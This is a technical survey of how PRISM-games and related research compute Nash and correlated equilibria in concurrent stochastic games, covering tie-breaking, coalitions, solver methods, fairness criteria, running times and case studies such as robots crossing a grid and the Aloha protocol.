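Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) prove in *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* that the total from backward induction can fall short of the best by any amount. They study games with neural networks, but the result also applies to ordinary concurrent stochastic games. In one of their tests, two vehicles on a small grid head for two parking spaces. Every move is worth −1, and one vehicle can earn a bonus of 5.5 on a particular cell. Backward induction gives a total of −5.0, although a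 subgame-perfect equilibrium with a total of −4.5 exists.

To find the true optimum, Yan and colleagues write the whole game tree as one optimisation problem. Every history has its own probabilities and values, the constraints require an equilibrium after each history, and the objective is the total value at the start. In the two-stage game, the solution can prescribe "high" after cooperation and "low" after anything else. The problem has 30 variables for this game, but about 2.1 million for a ten-stage game with two actions per player. Backward induction would solve ten tables for the longer game.

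The method that needs less computation starts from any subgame-perfect equilibrium, picks a history, and re-optimises only the choices along it. The result is still a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and its total is never lower than the original's, but it is not guaranteed to be the best one.

Yan and colleagues also prove that a game may have no subgame-perfect equilibrium with the largest possible total from every history on. The two-stage game is an example, since the largest total in stage 2 requires "high" after every history, which rules out the total of 12. The theorem's claim must therefore be read more narrowly, comparing a profile only with equilibria that are themselves the best from every later state on. Under this reading 8 is the correct answer, but the reading works only if no equilibria tie by dividing the same total differently.

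### How the tie-break can change the total

When several equilibria are welfare-optimal, the rule that favours the coalition named first can affect the total as well as its division. Suppose player 2 can stop the game at (2, 2) or continue to a state where both players choose between two options. They get (5, 1) if both choose the first option, (1, 5) if both choose the second, and (0, 0) if their choices differ. Both (5, 1) and (1, 5) are welfare-optimal in that state, with a total of 6. If the rule selects (5, 1), player 2 does better by stopping and the total is 4, whereas if it selects (1, 5), player 2 continues and the total is 6.

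If the query names player 1 first, the algorithm stores (5, 1). Player 2 would get only 1 by continuing, so player 2 stops and the reported total is 4. If the query names player 2 first, the algorithm stores (1, 5), player 2 continues, and the reported total is 6. The game is the same in both cases. The rule in Kwiatkowska and colleagues' earlier paper would not help, because neither of the optimal equilibria has equal values.

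This game does have an equilibrium that is optimal from every state, in which player 2 continues and the players then reach (1, 5). The algorithm does not find it when player 1 comes first. The convergence test also relies on the total being unique. The total is unique for a single table, but the total in one state can depend on how the algorithm broke a tie in a later state.

Both calculations follow from the published algorithm, so a user can trust some answers more than others. With a step limit, if the tool reports that the total is at least 5, it has found strategies that achieve this. If it reports that the total is below 5, a better equilibrium may still exist. Trying both orders of the coalitions is a quick test, but it does not cover games in which one tie should go to player 1 and another to player 2. A nested formula has the same problem, because the tool may leave out states that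 should satisfy the inner formula.

### Deviations inside a coalition

The guarantee rules out only changes that would benefit a coalition's joint objective. If the members actually share that objective, as two robots with one owner might, this includes any change that would benefit a single member, because a change by one member is also a change by the coalition.

The guarantee does not cover coalition members who have aims of their own, such as the silent member in the previous section's example. The tool would still report an equilibrium there, because the query gives the coalition only one objective. To find such cases, the user has to define a separate objective for each member, fix everyone else's strategies and compute the member's best result. If the coalition randomises jointly, the calculation must also include what the member learns from the shared random signal.

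Merging players can also remove equilibria. Take the three-user channel with success probabilities of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.5 for one, two and three simultaneous messages. Suppose there are two slots and each user has energy for one transmission. One user then transmits alone and the other two share a slot:

| Who has a slot alone | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
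| User 2 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| User 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

If the three users act separately, all these outcomes are equilibria. A user who leaves a shared slot ends up sharing the other one and still succeeds with probability 0.75. If users 2 and 3 instead form a coalition whose payoff is the number of messages it delivers, they use one slot each, because this delivers 1.7 messages on average, compared with 1.5 if they share a slot. User 1 therefore has to share a slot and succeeds with probability 0.75 in every equilibrium.

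## Three or more coalitions, correlated equilibria and fairness

If three users each have their own message to send, an equilibrium query with two coalitions has to treat two of them as one player. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* extends the method to any number of coalitions, each with its own objective. PRISM-games still solves one payoff table per state and step, but the tables now have three or more players.

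### Solving a table with three players

Suppose three users share a channel for one time slot. A user who waits gets 1, because they can still send their message by a slower route. A user who transmits alone gets 2, and users who transmit at the same time get nothing.

| Users who transmit | Payoff of each transmitter | Payoff of each waiting user |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 |
| One | 2 | 1 |
| Two | 0 | 1 |
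| All three | 0 | – |

If users 2 and 3 transmit with probabilities $q$ and $r$, user 1 expects $2(1-q)(1-r)$ from transmitting and 1 from waiting. User 1 is willing to randomise only if $(1-q)(1-r)=1/2$. This condition contains the product $qr$, so the linear encoding for two players no longer works. PRISM-games goes through the supports instead:

1. It deletes dominated actions and lists every combination of one support per player. If player $i$ has $|A_i|$ actions, there are $\prod_i(2^{|A_i|}-1)$ combinations, which makes 27 for the three users.
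2. It gives the equilibrium conditions for each combination to the SMT solver Z3, with a time limit of 20 milliseconds in the experiments. Z3 either proves that there is no solution, finds one, or runs out of time.
3. It passes every combination that Z3 has not ruled out to Ipopt, a nonlinear optimiser, which looks for the equilibrium with the highest total payoff for those supports.
4. It returns the best equilibrium from all the combinations.

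Let $B_i$ be the support of player $i$ and $b_i^*$ any one action in it. Ipopt's problem is then equivalent to

$$\text{maximise }\sum_i u_i(\sigma)\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_i(b,\sigma_{-i})=u_i(b_i^*,\sigma_{-i})\ \text{for } b\in B_i,\qquad u_i(a,\sigma_{-i})\le u_i(b_i^*,\sigma_{-i})\ \text{for } a\notin B_i$$

with positive probabilities on each support that sum to 1. For the three users, 7 of the 27 combinations contain an equilibrium:

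| Users who randomise | Combinations | With an equilibrium | What happens there | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3 | One user transmits and two wait | 4 |
| One | 12 | 0 | Transmitting is worth 2 or 0, never 1, so nobody is indifferent | – |
| Two | 6 | 3 | Two users transmit with probability 1/2 and the third waits | 3 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | Each transmits with probability $1-1/\sqrt2$, about 0.29 | 3 |

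The welfare-optimal equilibria are the three in which a single user transmits.

Because Ipopt maximises the total for each combination, the method avoids a problem with the two-player enumeration, which can miss the best of several equilibria with the same supports. But Ipopt is a local optimiser, so on a nonlinear problem it may stop at a solution that is only locally best, or find none where one exists. The reported total can therefore be too low.

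The 2020 experiments on GAMUT games show how much work Z3 saves.

| Game | Players | Actions each | Combinations | Ruled out by Z3 | Ipopt time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 3 | 4 | 3,375 | 3,236 | 18.9 s |
| Majority voting | 3 | 5 | 29,791 | 26,250 | 337 s |
| Covariant | 3 | 4 | 3,375 | 2,488 | 204 s |
| Covariant | 3 | 5 | 29,791 | 14,271 | 5,801 s |
| Covariant | 5 | 2 | 243 | 221 | 4.1 s |
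| Covariant | 5 | 3 | 16,807 | 6,600 | 5,002 s |

In the covariant game with three players and five actions, Z3 proved only about half of the combinations impossible within the time limit. It left almost all the rest undecided, and Ipopt needed more than an hour and a half for them. This was for a single table, and a stochastic game can require solving thousands.

### Stochastic games with several coalitions

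PRISM-games can stop building tables once one side's outcome is settled when there are two coalitions, but not when there are three. For example, if user 1's message has got through while users 2 and 3 are still competing, user 1 can still disturb either of them, and merging user 1 with one of them would give the merged pair an unfair advantage over the remaining user.

The algorithm therefore keeps all the players in the game and records which coalitions have succeeded and which have permanently failed. A coalition whose outcome is settled has the same payoff in every cell of the table, so any strategy is a best response for it. Each of the $m$ coalitions can be successful, failed or undecided, so a state can need up to $3^m$ separate calculations.

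One of the paper's case studies is Aloha, an early protocol for shared radio channels in which a user whose transmission fails waits a random number of slots before trying again.

| Case study | Players | States | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing | 3 | 17,017 | 96 s |
| Public good, 4 months | 3 | 279,182 | 1,459 s |
| Public good, 3 months | 4 | 399,980 | 100 s |
| Public good, 2 months | 5 | 59,294 | 2,291 s |
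| Aloha with a deadline | 4 | 1,472,612 | 819 s |
| Aloha with a deadline | 5 | 176,777 | 466 s |
| Medium access, 20 steps | 3 | 33,886 | 6,448 s |
| Medium access, 5 steps | 4 | 15,936 | 3,581 s |

The number of states is a poor predictor of running time. The public good game with five players has about a seventh as many states as the one with four, but took 23 times as long. Each player has three actions, so each table has 16,807 combinations of supports with five players and 2,401 with four. Aloha is fast for its size, probably because users waiting after a failure have no choice to make, so many of its tables are small.

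In the secret sharing protocol, three agents each hold one share of a secret and need all three to reconstruct it. Each flips a biased coin that shows heads with probability α and should send their share if it does. An agent who cheats may learn the secret alone, which is worth 2 in the model, compared with 1 if everybody learns it and 0 if the agent does not. According to the theory behind the protocol, an agent facing two honest agents gains by cheating if

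$$\frac{2\alpha^2}{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2}>1,$$

that is, if α exceeds 0.5. PRISM-games found the same threshold. When one of the other agents was faulty with probability 0.2, a case the formula does not cover, cheating already paid above 0.4.

In the public good game, players invest in a common pot, which is multiplied by a factor $f$ and shared equally. With three players, an investor gets back $f/3$ of each euro. For a single round with $f=3$, every profile is an equilibrium, because a player's own investment makes no difference to their payoff, although the paper counts two. The welfare-optimal equilibrium is still for everybody to invest everything.

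For $f$ below 3, nobody should invest in the last month or, by backward induction, in any earlier month. Yet the paper reports that players begin to invest as $f$ rises above 2. The model must therefore differ from its description, perhaps because PRISM's state variables hold whole numbers, which forces rounding.

### Correlated equilibria by linear programming

The products of probabilities arise because the players randomise independently. In a correlated equilibrium a mediator draws the joint action, so one can treat the probability of each joint action as a single unknown. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, added this kind of equilibrium to PRISM-games. Let $p(a)$ be the probability of the joint action $a$. The welfare-optimal correlated equilibrium is the solution of

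$$\text{maximise }\sum_a p(a)\sum_i u_i(a)$$
$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i,a_{-i})\,\bigl(u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\bigr)\ge 0\quad\text{for all } i,\ a_i\ne a_i'$$
$$\sum_a p(a)=1,\qquad p(a)\ge 0$$

The constraint in the second line ensures that a player who receives the advice $a_i$ does not gain by playing $a_i'$ instead. There is one such constraint for every player and every ordered pair of that player's actions.

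In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers approach each other, and each can go or yield. The payoffs here are from *Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026), which uses them in a version of an example by Robert Aumann, who introduced correlated equilibria in 1974.

| | Driver 2 goes | Driver 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 goes | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Driver 1 yields | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

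Write $p_{GY}$ for the probability that driver 1 goes and driver 2 yields, and similarly for the other cells. The four advice constraints are:

- Driver 1, told to go: $p_{GY}\ge p_{GG}$
- Driver 1, told to yield: $p_{YG}\ge p_{YY}$
- Driver 2, told to go: $p_{YG}\ge p_{GG}$
- Driver 2, told to yield: $p_{GY}\ge p_{YY}$

The total payoff is $5+p_{YY}-5p_{GG}$, so the mediator should never tell both drivers to go and should tell both to yield as often as possible. Since $p_{YY}$ cannot exceed $p_{GY}$ or $p_{YG}$, its maximum is 1/3. The mediator then chooses each of the three outcomes without a crash with probability 1/3, and each driver's expected payoff is 8/3.

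The best correlated equilibrium has a total payoff of 16/3, or about 5.33. The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes and the other yields, for a total of 5. In the third, each driver goes or yields with probability 1/2 and gets 2 on average. The best correlated equilibrium is therefore about 7 percent better than the best Nash equilibrium. Both drivers yielding would give a higher total of 6, but it is not an equilibrium.

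A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which $p$ is a product of independent strategies. Requiring independence makes Nash equilibria hard to compute, and the linear program does not require it. Solving a linear program takes time polynomial in its size, and this one has one variable per cell of the table and few constraints. For eight players with three actions each, it has 6,561 variables and 48 advice constraints, whereas support enumeration would involve 5,764,801 combinations. However, the table grows exponentially with the number of players.

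Rudov and colleagues prove that, apart from exceptional payoffs, whenever three or more players randomise in a Nash equilibrium, some other correlated equilibrium has a higher total payoff. Take $n$ players with two actions each. There are $2n$ advice constraints, so by linear programming theory a corner of the set of correlated equilibria gives positive probability to at most $2n+1$ joint actions. If all $n$ players randomise independently, all $2^n$ joint actions have positive probability. For three players that is 8, more than the 7 possible at a corner, so the equilibrium is not a corner. Rudov and colleagues extend this argument to larger games. The last row of the three-user example fits their result, since a mediator who picks one user at random to transmit raises the total from 3 to 4.

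### What the mediator has to provide

The players need a mediator or a device that sends each of them a signal recommending an action. Nobody has to enforce the advice, since following it is in each player's interest, but the players must trust that the mediator uses the agreed probabilities. Kwiatkowska and colleagues call the signal public, although in their definition each player acts only on their own part of it.

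The correlated equilibrium in chicken depends on each driver seeing only their own instruction. A driver told to yield does not know whether the other will go or yield, and expects 2 from either action. If the driver could see that the other had also been told to yield, going would give 4 instead of 3. With a fully public signal, such as a traffic light, the players can only randomise between Nash equilibria, and their total payoff cannot exceed 5.

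Like a Nash equilibrium, a correlated equilibrium only rules out gains from deviations by one player, or by one coalition that the query names. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium, but both players would gain if they both cooperated. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) considers deviations by any group of players. A profile that no group can improve on often does not exist, so the paper's algorithm computes a profile that minimises the largest average gain of any group. It also finds the highest total payoff for a given limit on what a single player can gain by deviating. PRISM-games has no comparable query.

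### Choosing the fairest equilibrium

A welfare-optimal equilibrium can distribute payoffs very unevenly. The 2022 paper therefore adds a second criterion, social fairness, which selects the equilibrium with the smallest difference between the highest and lowest payoffs.

Its example has three cars at an intersection. Cars 1 and 3 can proceed together, but car 2 crosses the path of both. A car that proceeds safely gets 5 and a car that yields gets −5, unless all three yield, in which case each gets −10. In an accident, a car loses 100 or 1,000, depending on who had the right of way.

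| Criterion | What happens | Payoffs of cars 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best total, Nash or correlated | Cars 1 and 3 proceed, car 2 yields | 5, −5, 5 |
| Fairest correlated | A fair coin decides whether car 2 or the other two proceed | 0, 0, 0 |
| Fairest Nash | Car 1 yields, and the others yield with probabilities 0.86 and 0.985 | −9.25, −9.93, −9.32 |

The fairest Nash equilibrium leaves every car worse off than the welfare-optimal one, so it is fair only in that they all do badly. Maximising the lowest payoff, a criterion the paper mentions but does not use, would not select the fairest equilibrium, because its lowest payoff is below the −5 that the worst-off car gets in the welfare-optimal one.

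Minimising the payoff gap may not single out one equilibrium either. In chicken, correlated equilibria can give both drivers the same payoff, anywhere from 5/3 to 8/3. All of these have a gap of zero, so a user would need a second objective, such as the total payoff, to select the best one.

Minimising a gap also assumes that the players' payoffs are on the same scale. Multiplying all of driver 1's payoffs by three changes nobody's incentives, so the Nash equilibria stay the same. But their payoffs become (12, 1), (3, 4) and (6, 2), and the fairest is now the one in which driver 1 yields rather than the one in which both drivers randomise. *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (2026) classifies fairness measures by the comparisons between players that they require. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over a fallback outcome, does not depend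 on such scaling. Someone who compares one robot's energy use with another's travel time in PRISM-games has to choose the units with care, whether the aim is fairness or total welfare.

### Queries, speed and payoffs

According to PRISM's manual, the first word in braces in `<<p1:p2>>{corr,fair}max=?(...)` is `nash` or `corr`, and the second is `social` or `fair`. Without braces, PRISM computes the welfare-optimal Nash equilibrium. The manual describes only queries with two coalitions, although the 2022 overview by Kwiatkowska and colleagues also lists a solver for three or more. The fairest Nash equilibrium is available only for two coalitions.

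For two players, finding the fairest equilibrium takes no longer than finding the welfare-optimal one, because PRISM-games lists all the equilibria anyway. For correlated equilibria, finding the fairest is much slower. Kwiatkowska and colleagues define the highest and lowest payoffs through "if … then" conditions, which the linear solver Gurobi does not accept, so they use Z3. One can avoid these conditions by adding two variables $t$ and $s$, requiring $s\le u_i\le t$ for the expected payoff $u_i$ of every player, and minimising $t-s$. This is again a linear program, hardly larger than the one for welfare.

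The 2022 paper reports these times for one-shot games, with a limit of 30 minutes:

| Game | Players | Actions each | Best Nash | Best correlated | Fairest correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 2 | 10 | 5.8 s | 0.07 s | 0.7 s |
| Majority voting | 3 | 4 | 25.8 s | 0.08 s | 0.3 s |
| Covariant | 3 | 4 | 598.5 s | 0.08 s | 2.9 s |
| Covariant | 8 | 3 | over 30 min | 22.8 s | over 30 min |
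| Covariant | 10 | 2 | over 30 min | 1.2 s | over 30 min |

In stochastic games the differences are smaller. The limit was two hours, and a dash means that the paper gives no time.

| Case study | Players | States | Best Nash | Best correlated | Fairest correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha | 2 | 2,778 | 2.2 s | 2.1 s | 23.3 s |
| Aloha | 4 | 68,689 | 1,043 s | 59 s | – |
| Aloha | 4 | 159,892 | 1,028 s | 225 s | – |
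| Aloha | 5 | 1,797,742 | – | 4,937 s | over 2 h |
| Power control | 2 | 32,812 | 565 s | 178 s | – |
| Public good | 3 | 16,202 | 27.5 s | 1.9 s | – |
| Public good | 4 | 391,961 | 71.9 s | 35.3 s | – |
| Investors | 2 | 71,731 | – | 47.5 s | 2,402 s |

For Aloha with two users, computing correlated equilibria is no faster than computing Nash equilibria, but with four users it is 5 to 18 times faster. Computing correlated equilibria for a public good game with five players and 59,294 states took 5.2 seconds. In 2020, computing Nash equilibria for a version of the same size but with a different factor took 2,291 seconds.

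Correlation does not always improve the payoffs. In Aloha, the best Nash equilibrium is also the best correlated equilibrium. The users take turns, and a user whose transmission fails lets the others try first. The user who goes first has the lowest expected time and the last user the highest. In the fairest correlated equilibrium, a shared signal picks who transmits next, so all users have the same expected time, and the total differs from the optimum by less than 2 percent. The total is further from the optimum in the fairest Nash equilibrium, which the paper computes only for two users, because the users sometimes transmit at the same time.

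In the power control game with two phones, Nash and correlated equilibria again coincide. With three phones, correlation helps because the signal can determine which phone tries next after a failed attempt to raise the power level. In the best Nash equilibrium, the phones randomise independently and sometimes interfere with each other. The comparison covers only a maximum power level of 2, since the Nash computation timed out for higher levels. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also report that correlation gives every player a higher payoff in the public good game. Under the rules as described, however, neither kind of equilibrium would have any player investing when $f$ is below the number of players, so this gain depends on unexplained details of the model.

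### The best equilibrium of the whole game

Correlated equilibria and fairness change how PRISM-games solves each table, but not how it passes values between states during iteration, so the problems with that iteration remain. In the oscillating game from the previous section, only one player moves in each state, so a mediator has nothing to coordinate and the values still alternate.

Another problem is that making the fairest choice in each state may not give the fairest overall outcome. Suppose player 1 receives 3 in the first step, whatever anyone does. In the second step, both players choose A or B. They get (2, 2) if both choose A, (1, 4) if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. A fairness query selects (2, 2) for the second step, which gives (5, 2) overall. A welfare query selects (1, 4) because its total is higher, which gives a fairer overall outcome of (4, 4).

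*Value-Set Iteration* (Gan and Majumdar, 2025) shows how to find the best correlated equilibrium of a whole stochastic game when players discount future rewards. The mediator's advice may depend on the entire history, so it can reward cooperation and punish deviations later. The algorithm stores a set of achievable payoff combinations for each state, whereas PRISM-games stores only one combination. It starts with sets that are too large and repeatedly removes combinations that no advice can support, given the sets for the next states.

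One example shows why a long finite horizon is no substitute for an infinite one. Two players keep playing as long as both cooperate, and the game ends as soon as one defects. With a discount factor of 2/3, both can cooperate forever in equilibrium. If the game has a fixed last step, defecting is better there, so it is also better one step earlier, and so on back to the start, however long the game is.

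The algorithm finds an equilibrium whose value is within ε of the best, if one allows players to gain up to δ from disobeying. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the table and in $1/(\varepsilon\delta(1-\gamma))$, where γ is the discount factor, but the exponent grows with the number of players. Gan and Majumdar prove that, without the allowance δ, even getting within a constant factor of the best value of a whole game is NP-hard, although the one-state linear program is easy to solve. Their paper gives proofs but no implementation, and PRISM-games' equilibrium objectives do not include its discounted rewards. In PRISM-games' *Publications* list, the next work on equilibria after the 2022 paper by the same four people is from 2024 and concerns psychological games, in which payoffs also depend on the players' beliefs.

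## Running times and what the case studies show

Even a modest game can require PRISM-games to solve millions of payoff tables. In 2020, Kwiatkowska and colleagues measured how large a two-coalition game the tool can handle on a 2.10 GHz Intel Xeon processor with 16 GB of memory, allowing two hours per query.

### How large a game can be

The table shows some of the largest equilibrium queries that finished. In the robot game, two robots cross a square grid in opposite directions. In the futures market, two investors decide each month whether to invest, and the market bars each of them at random. Medium access, Aloha and power control extend games from earlier sections. The last column gives the time spent solving the Markov decision processes that remain once one side's outcome is settled.

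| Game and objectives | States | Average actions per coalition | Rounds | Payoff tables | Decision processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, 16 × 16 grid, 16 steps | 65,026 | 2.8 and 2.8 | 16 | 22 s | 35 s |
| Robots, 24 × 24 grid, 24 steps | 330,626 | 2.8 and 2.8 | 24 | 1,365 s | 375 s |
| Robots, 16 × 16 grid, fewest expected steps | 65,026 | 2.8 and 2.8 | 28 | 3,272 s | 12 s |
| Medium access, three users, 25 steps | 150,226 | 2.0 and 3.9 | 25 | 565 s | 0 s |
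| Futures market, 18 months | 467,497 | 1.3 and 1.3 | 37 | 4,326 s | 32 s |
| Power control, deadline for one phone | 3,806,240 | 1.9 and 1.9 | 20 | 847 s | 499 s |
| Aloha with a deadline | 2,237,981 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 22 | 103 s | 40 s |

The Aloha game has 34 times as many states as the 16 × 16 robot game but took a small fraction of the time of the expected-steps query. Payoff tables took about 2 microseconds per state per round for Aloha and 1.8 milliseconds for the robots. In most Aloha states, neither coalition has a choice, so there is nothing to solve. When each coalition has two actions, there are 9 pairs of supports to consider. With three actions each, there are 49, whereas doubling the number of states only doubles the work.

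Coalitions in these equilibrium tests had at most four actions in any state. Solving would probably be slow with more actions, since a single random table with 16 actions per player took about 40 minutes in the one-shot tests.

Zero-sum queries are much faster because each table needs only a linear program. When one robot minimises its expected steps against a hostile opponent on the 16 × 16 grid, the numerical part takes 97 seconds instead of 3,272. Kwiatkowska and colleagues estimate that, if players have choices in almost every state, two hours is enough to solve zero-sum queries with hundreds of thousands of states, but equilibrium queries with only tens of thousands. Their own results are better than this for some queries with a step limit, such as medium access and the 24 × 24 robot game, but the estimate fits the expected-steps query much better. It appears in almost the same words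 in their earlier paper on equilibria, which used the slower solver Z3.

The numbers of states and actions, even taken together, do not predict the running time. In another medium access query, user 1 wants to deliver a certain number of messages and the coalition of users 2 and 3 wants to deliver twice as many. With energy for six transmissions per user and a target of four messages for user 1, the game has 122,948 states and its tables took 1,639 seconds. With a target of six, the game has 138,916 states and its tables took 94 seconds. Ties are a likely cause, since Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that the search performs particularly badly when players are indifferent between actions.

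### Older and newer measurements

Kwiatkowska and colleagues' earlier paper reports a time of 6,937 seconds for a medium access game with two users, 25,921 states and 160 steps. That is about 1.7 milliseconds per table, although almost every table had only two actions per player. The 2020 medium access query listed above took about 0.15 milliseconds per table, with more actions. The group attributes its gains mainly to faster SMT solving and smaller models. It has published the model files, logs and a sample command for the earlier experiments.

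In January 2026, He and Parker repeated some of the 2020 queries on a 3.2 GHz Apple M1 with 16 GB of memory, as a baseline for their work on uncertain probabilities. The robot game on a 12 × 12 grid with 12 steps took 8.6 seconds, down from 12 seconds in 2020. On a 4 × 4 grid where only one robot has a deadline, set at 16 steps, the time fell from 12 seconds to 2.

Their medium access queries took 578 seconds for 10,591 states and 1,148 seconds for 33,886. In 2020, games of these sizes took 66 and 193 seconds, but the queries were different. Both coalitions had 25 steps in 2020, whereas in 2026 one had 20 and the other 25. He and Parker also conclude that the number of actions matters more than the number of states.

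Researchers who need exact equilibria repeatedly choose much smaller games. In *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, He and Parker (2026) tested a learning algorithm by comparing its results with those of PRISM-games on six small games.

### The symbolic engine for turn-based games

Storing every transition separately can also exhaust memory. *Symbolic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Turn-based Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) uses decision diagrams instead. Each state, action and player is written as a string of bits. The diagram branches on one bit at a time and ends in a number, such as a transition probability. It stores identical parts once, so a regular model can take up little space. One game with 17 million states needs a diagram of only 118,262 nodes.

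The comparison with the explicit engine used a 2.10 GHz Xeon with 16 GB of memory for Java:

| Turn-based game | States | Build, explicit | Build, symbolic | Solve, explicit | Solve, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigating near a human | 8,732,493 | 10,010 s | 2.7 s | 323 s | 62 s |
| Robot navigating near a human, larger | 17,052,941 | out of memory | 4.8 s | – | 169 s |
| Futures market, three investors | 4,058,751 | 48.5 s | 0.1 s | 256 s | 16 s |
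| Intruder avoiding an observer | 1,436,404 | 18.8 s | 1.0 s | 1,558 s | 161 s |
| Scheduling tasks on faulty processors | 9,623,138 | 169 s | 4.6 s | 1,934 s | 6,636 s |

The symbolic engine built every model faster, and its strategies were smaller. For the robot game with 8.7 million states, its strategy took 4.6 MB instead of 33.3 MB. The symbolic engine was slower at solving the scheduling game, where almost all the time went into value iteration. The values of different states probably became so varied that the diagrams had few identical parts to share.

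All these solving times are for zero-sum queries. The 2022 paper also sketches a method for Nash equilibria. The method has no payoff tables to solve, so it only has to find all the actions that are best for the coalition whose turn it is and choose the one with the highest total payoff for all players.

A symbolic engine for concurrent games would not remove the main bottleneck in equilibrium queries, which is solving the game. The 24 × 24 robot game took 63 seconds to build and 1,740 seconds to solve.

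### Two robots crossing a grid

In the robot game, each robot starts in the corner that the other wants to reach. A robot can move only towards its goal, either diagonally or straight. With probability 0.25, it slips into one of the two neighbouring directions. The robots crash if they are in the same cell at the same time.

The first case has no deadline. The table gives the probability of reaching the goal without a crash, first the one robot 1 can guarantee in a zero-sum query and then the one in the welfare-optimal equilibrium.

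| Grid | Robot 1 against a hostile robot 2 | Each robot in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 0.9116 | 1 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.9392 | 1 |
| 20 × 20 | 0.9581 | 1 |

In equilibrium, both robots succeed with certainty on every grid that is 4 × 4 or larger, because they have enough time to avoid each other. The gain is largest on small grids, at about 9 percentage points for 5 × 5.

This gain depends on both robots playing the same equilibrium. If robot 2 were hostile on the 10 × 10 grid, no strategy could guarantee robot 1 more than 0.9392, and its equilibrium strategy might guarantee less. Hostile play also does fairly little damage in this model, because a hostile robot can move only towards its own goal and cannot chase the other.

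With a deadline, the robots can get in each other's way even if neither is trying to. The shortest route on an *l* × *l* grid is the diagonal, which takes *l* − 1 moves. If the robots have exactly that many steps, both take the diagonal in the welfare-optimal equilibrium. They meet in the centre cell if *l* is odd, but swap cells in the middle without ever sharing one if *l* is even. On a 5 × 5 grid, both reach the centre after two moves if neither slips, so they crash with probability at least 0.75⁴, or about 0.32.

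If the deadline on an odd grid is slightly longer, it is no longer an equilibrium for both robots to take the diagonal, because the lower risk of a crash on a longer route outweighs the higher risk of running out of time. It is not an equilibrium for both to go around either, because each would then do better by switching to the diagonal. In equilibrium, one robot takes the diagonal and the other goes around, as in the game of chicken. The robot on the diagonal is more likely to succeed.

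The roles could equally well be swapped, and PRISM-games breaks such ties in favour of the coalition that the query names first. If two owners run the tool separately and each names their own robot first, each gets a strategy that sends their robot along the diagonal, and both robots head for the centre. An equilibrium computed by the tool is therefore useful only if the owners agree on which one to play.

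Cooperation does not help much when time is very short. He and Parker report that when the number of steps equals the width of the grid, the two robots' success probabilities in equilibrium sum to 1.55 on a 4 × 4 grid, 0.92 on 8 × 8 and 0.49 on 12 × 12. On the largest of these grids, a robot succeeds about a quarter of the time on average.

### Who gains in the other case studies

In the group's earlier paper, one version of medium access has two users with energy for five transmissions each. A lone transmission succeeds with probability 0.9, and simultaneous ones succeed with probability 0.75 each. In the computed equilibrium, both users transmit all the time when there are few slots and take turns when there are more. With five slots, each user delivers 5 × 0.75 = 3.75 messages on average. With ten or more, each delivers 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, which is 20 percent more. If each user instead wants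 all five messages to get through, the probability of success rises from 0.75⁵, about 0.24, to 0.9⁵, about 0.59.

Most of the improvement from 3.75 to 4.5 comes from having more time. With ten slots, a user who transmits in five randomly chosen slots collides with a hostile opponent at most 2.5 times on average. The user loses 0.15 messages per collision, so they can guarantee at least 4.125. The equilibrium adds at most 0.375 messages to this, and the advantage shrinks as the number of slots grows.

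In the power control case study, if one of the two phones raises its power level, its reward rises by more than the other's falls, so the total increases. If both raise their power, interference lowers both rewards. The welfare-optimal equilibrium therefore favours one phone.

In the Aloha case study, cooperation can break down near a deadline. Two users benefit from letting one of them try first. If that attempt fails, both transmit at the next opportunity, because neither has time to wait any longer.

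For the futures market, Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that an investor's guaranteed expected profit over three months rises from 3.75 in a turn-based model to about 4.33 in a concurrent one. In both models the investor plays against everyone else, so the gain does not come from using equilibria. In the turn-based model, the market sees the investors' decisions before it acts, so the investor does best to invest in the first month, when the market cannot bar anyone. In the concurrent model, the investor can stay unpredictable by investing in the first month with a probability of about 0.49.

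To measure the benefit of equilibria more systematically, Kwiatkowska and colleagues first compute one coalition's best strategy against a hostile opponent, then calculate the worst and best results the other coalition could get against that strategy. Compared with this baseline, at least one side gains from the equilibrium in every case study. In all but one, neither side loses, and in that one the gains far outweigh the losses. But the baseline assumes that one side prepares for the worst, which is a pessimistic way to play against someone whose goals are different but not opposite. The comparison also leaves out simpler rules that real users might agree on, such as fixed time slots for transmitting.

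## Uncertain transition probabilities and neural perception

Every tool so far treats the numbers in its model as exact, but a figure such as a 0.9 probability that a lone message arrives usually comes from a limited number of measurements. If 90 of 100 test messages arrived, the true probability could easily be anywhere from 0.83 to 0.94. An equilibrium computed for 0.9 may not be one at 0.85, because a player may then gain by deviating. In January 2026, He and Parker extended PRISM-games to models that give a range for each probability.

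### Intervals and an imagined opponent

In an interval concurrent stochastic game, every transition has a lower and an upper bound on its probability. An imagined opponent, called nature, chooses the actual probabilities separately for each state and joint action, keeping them within these bounds and making them sum to 1. Every possible transition must have a positive lower bound, so nature cannot remove it.

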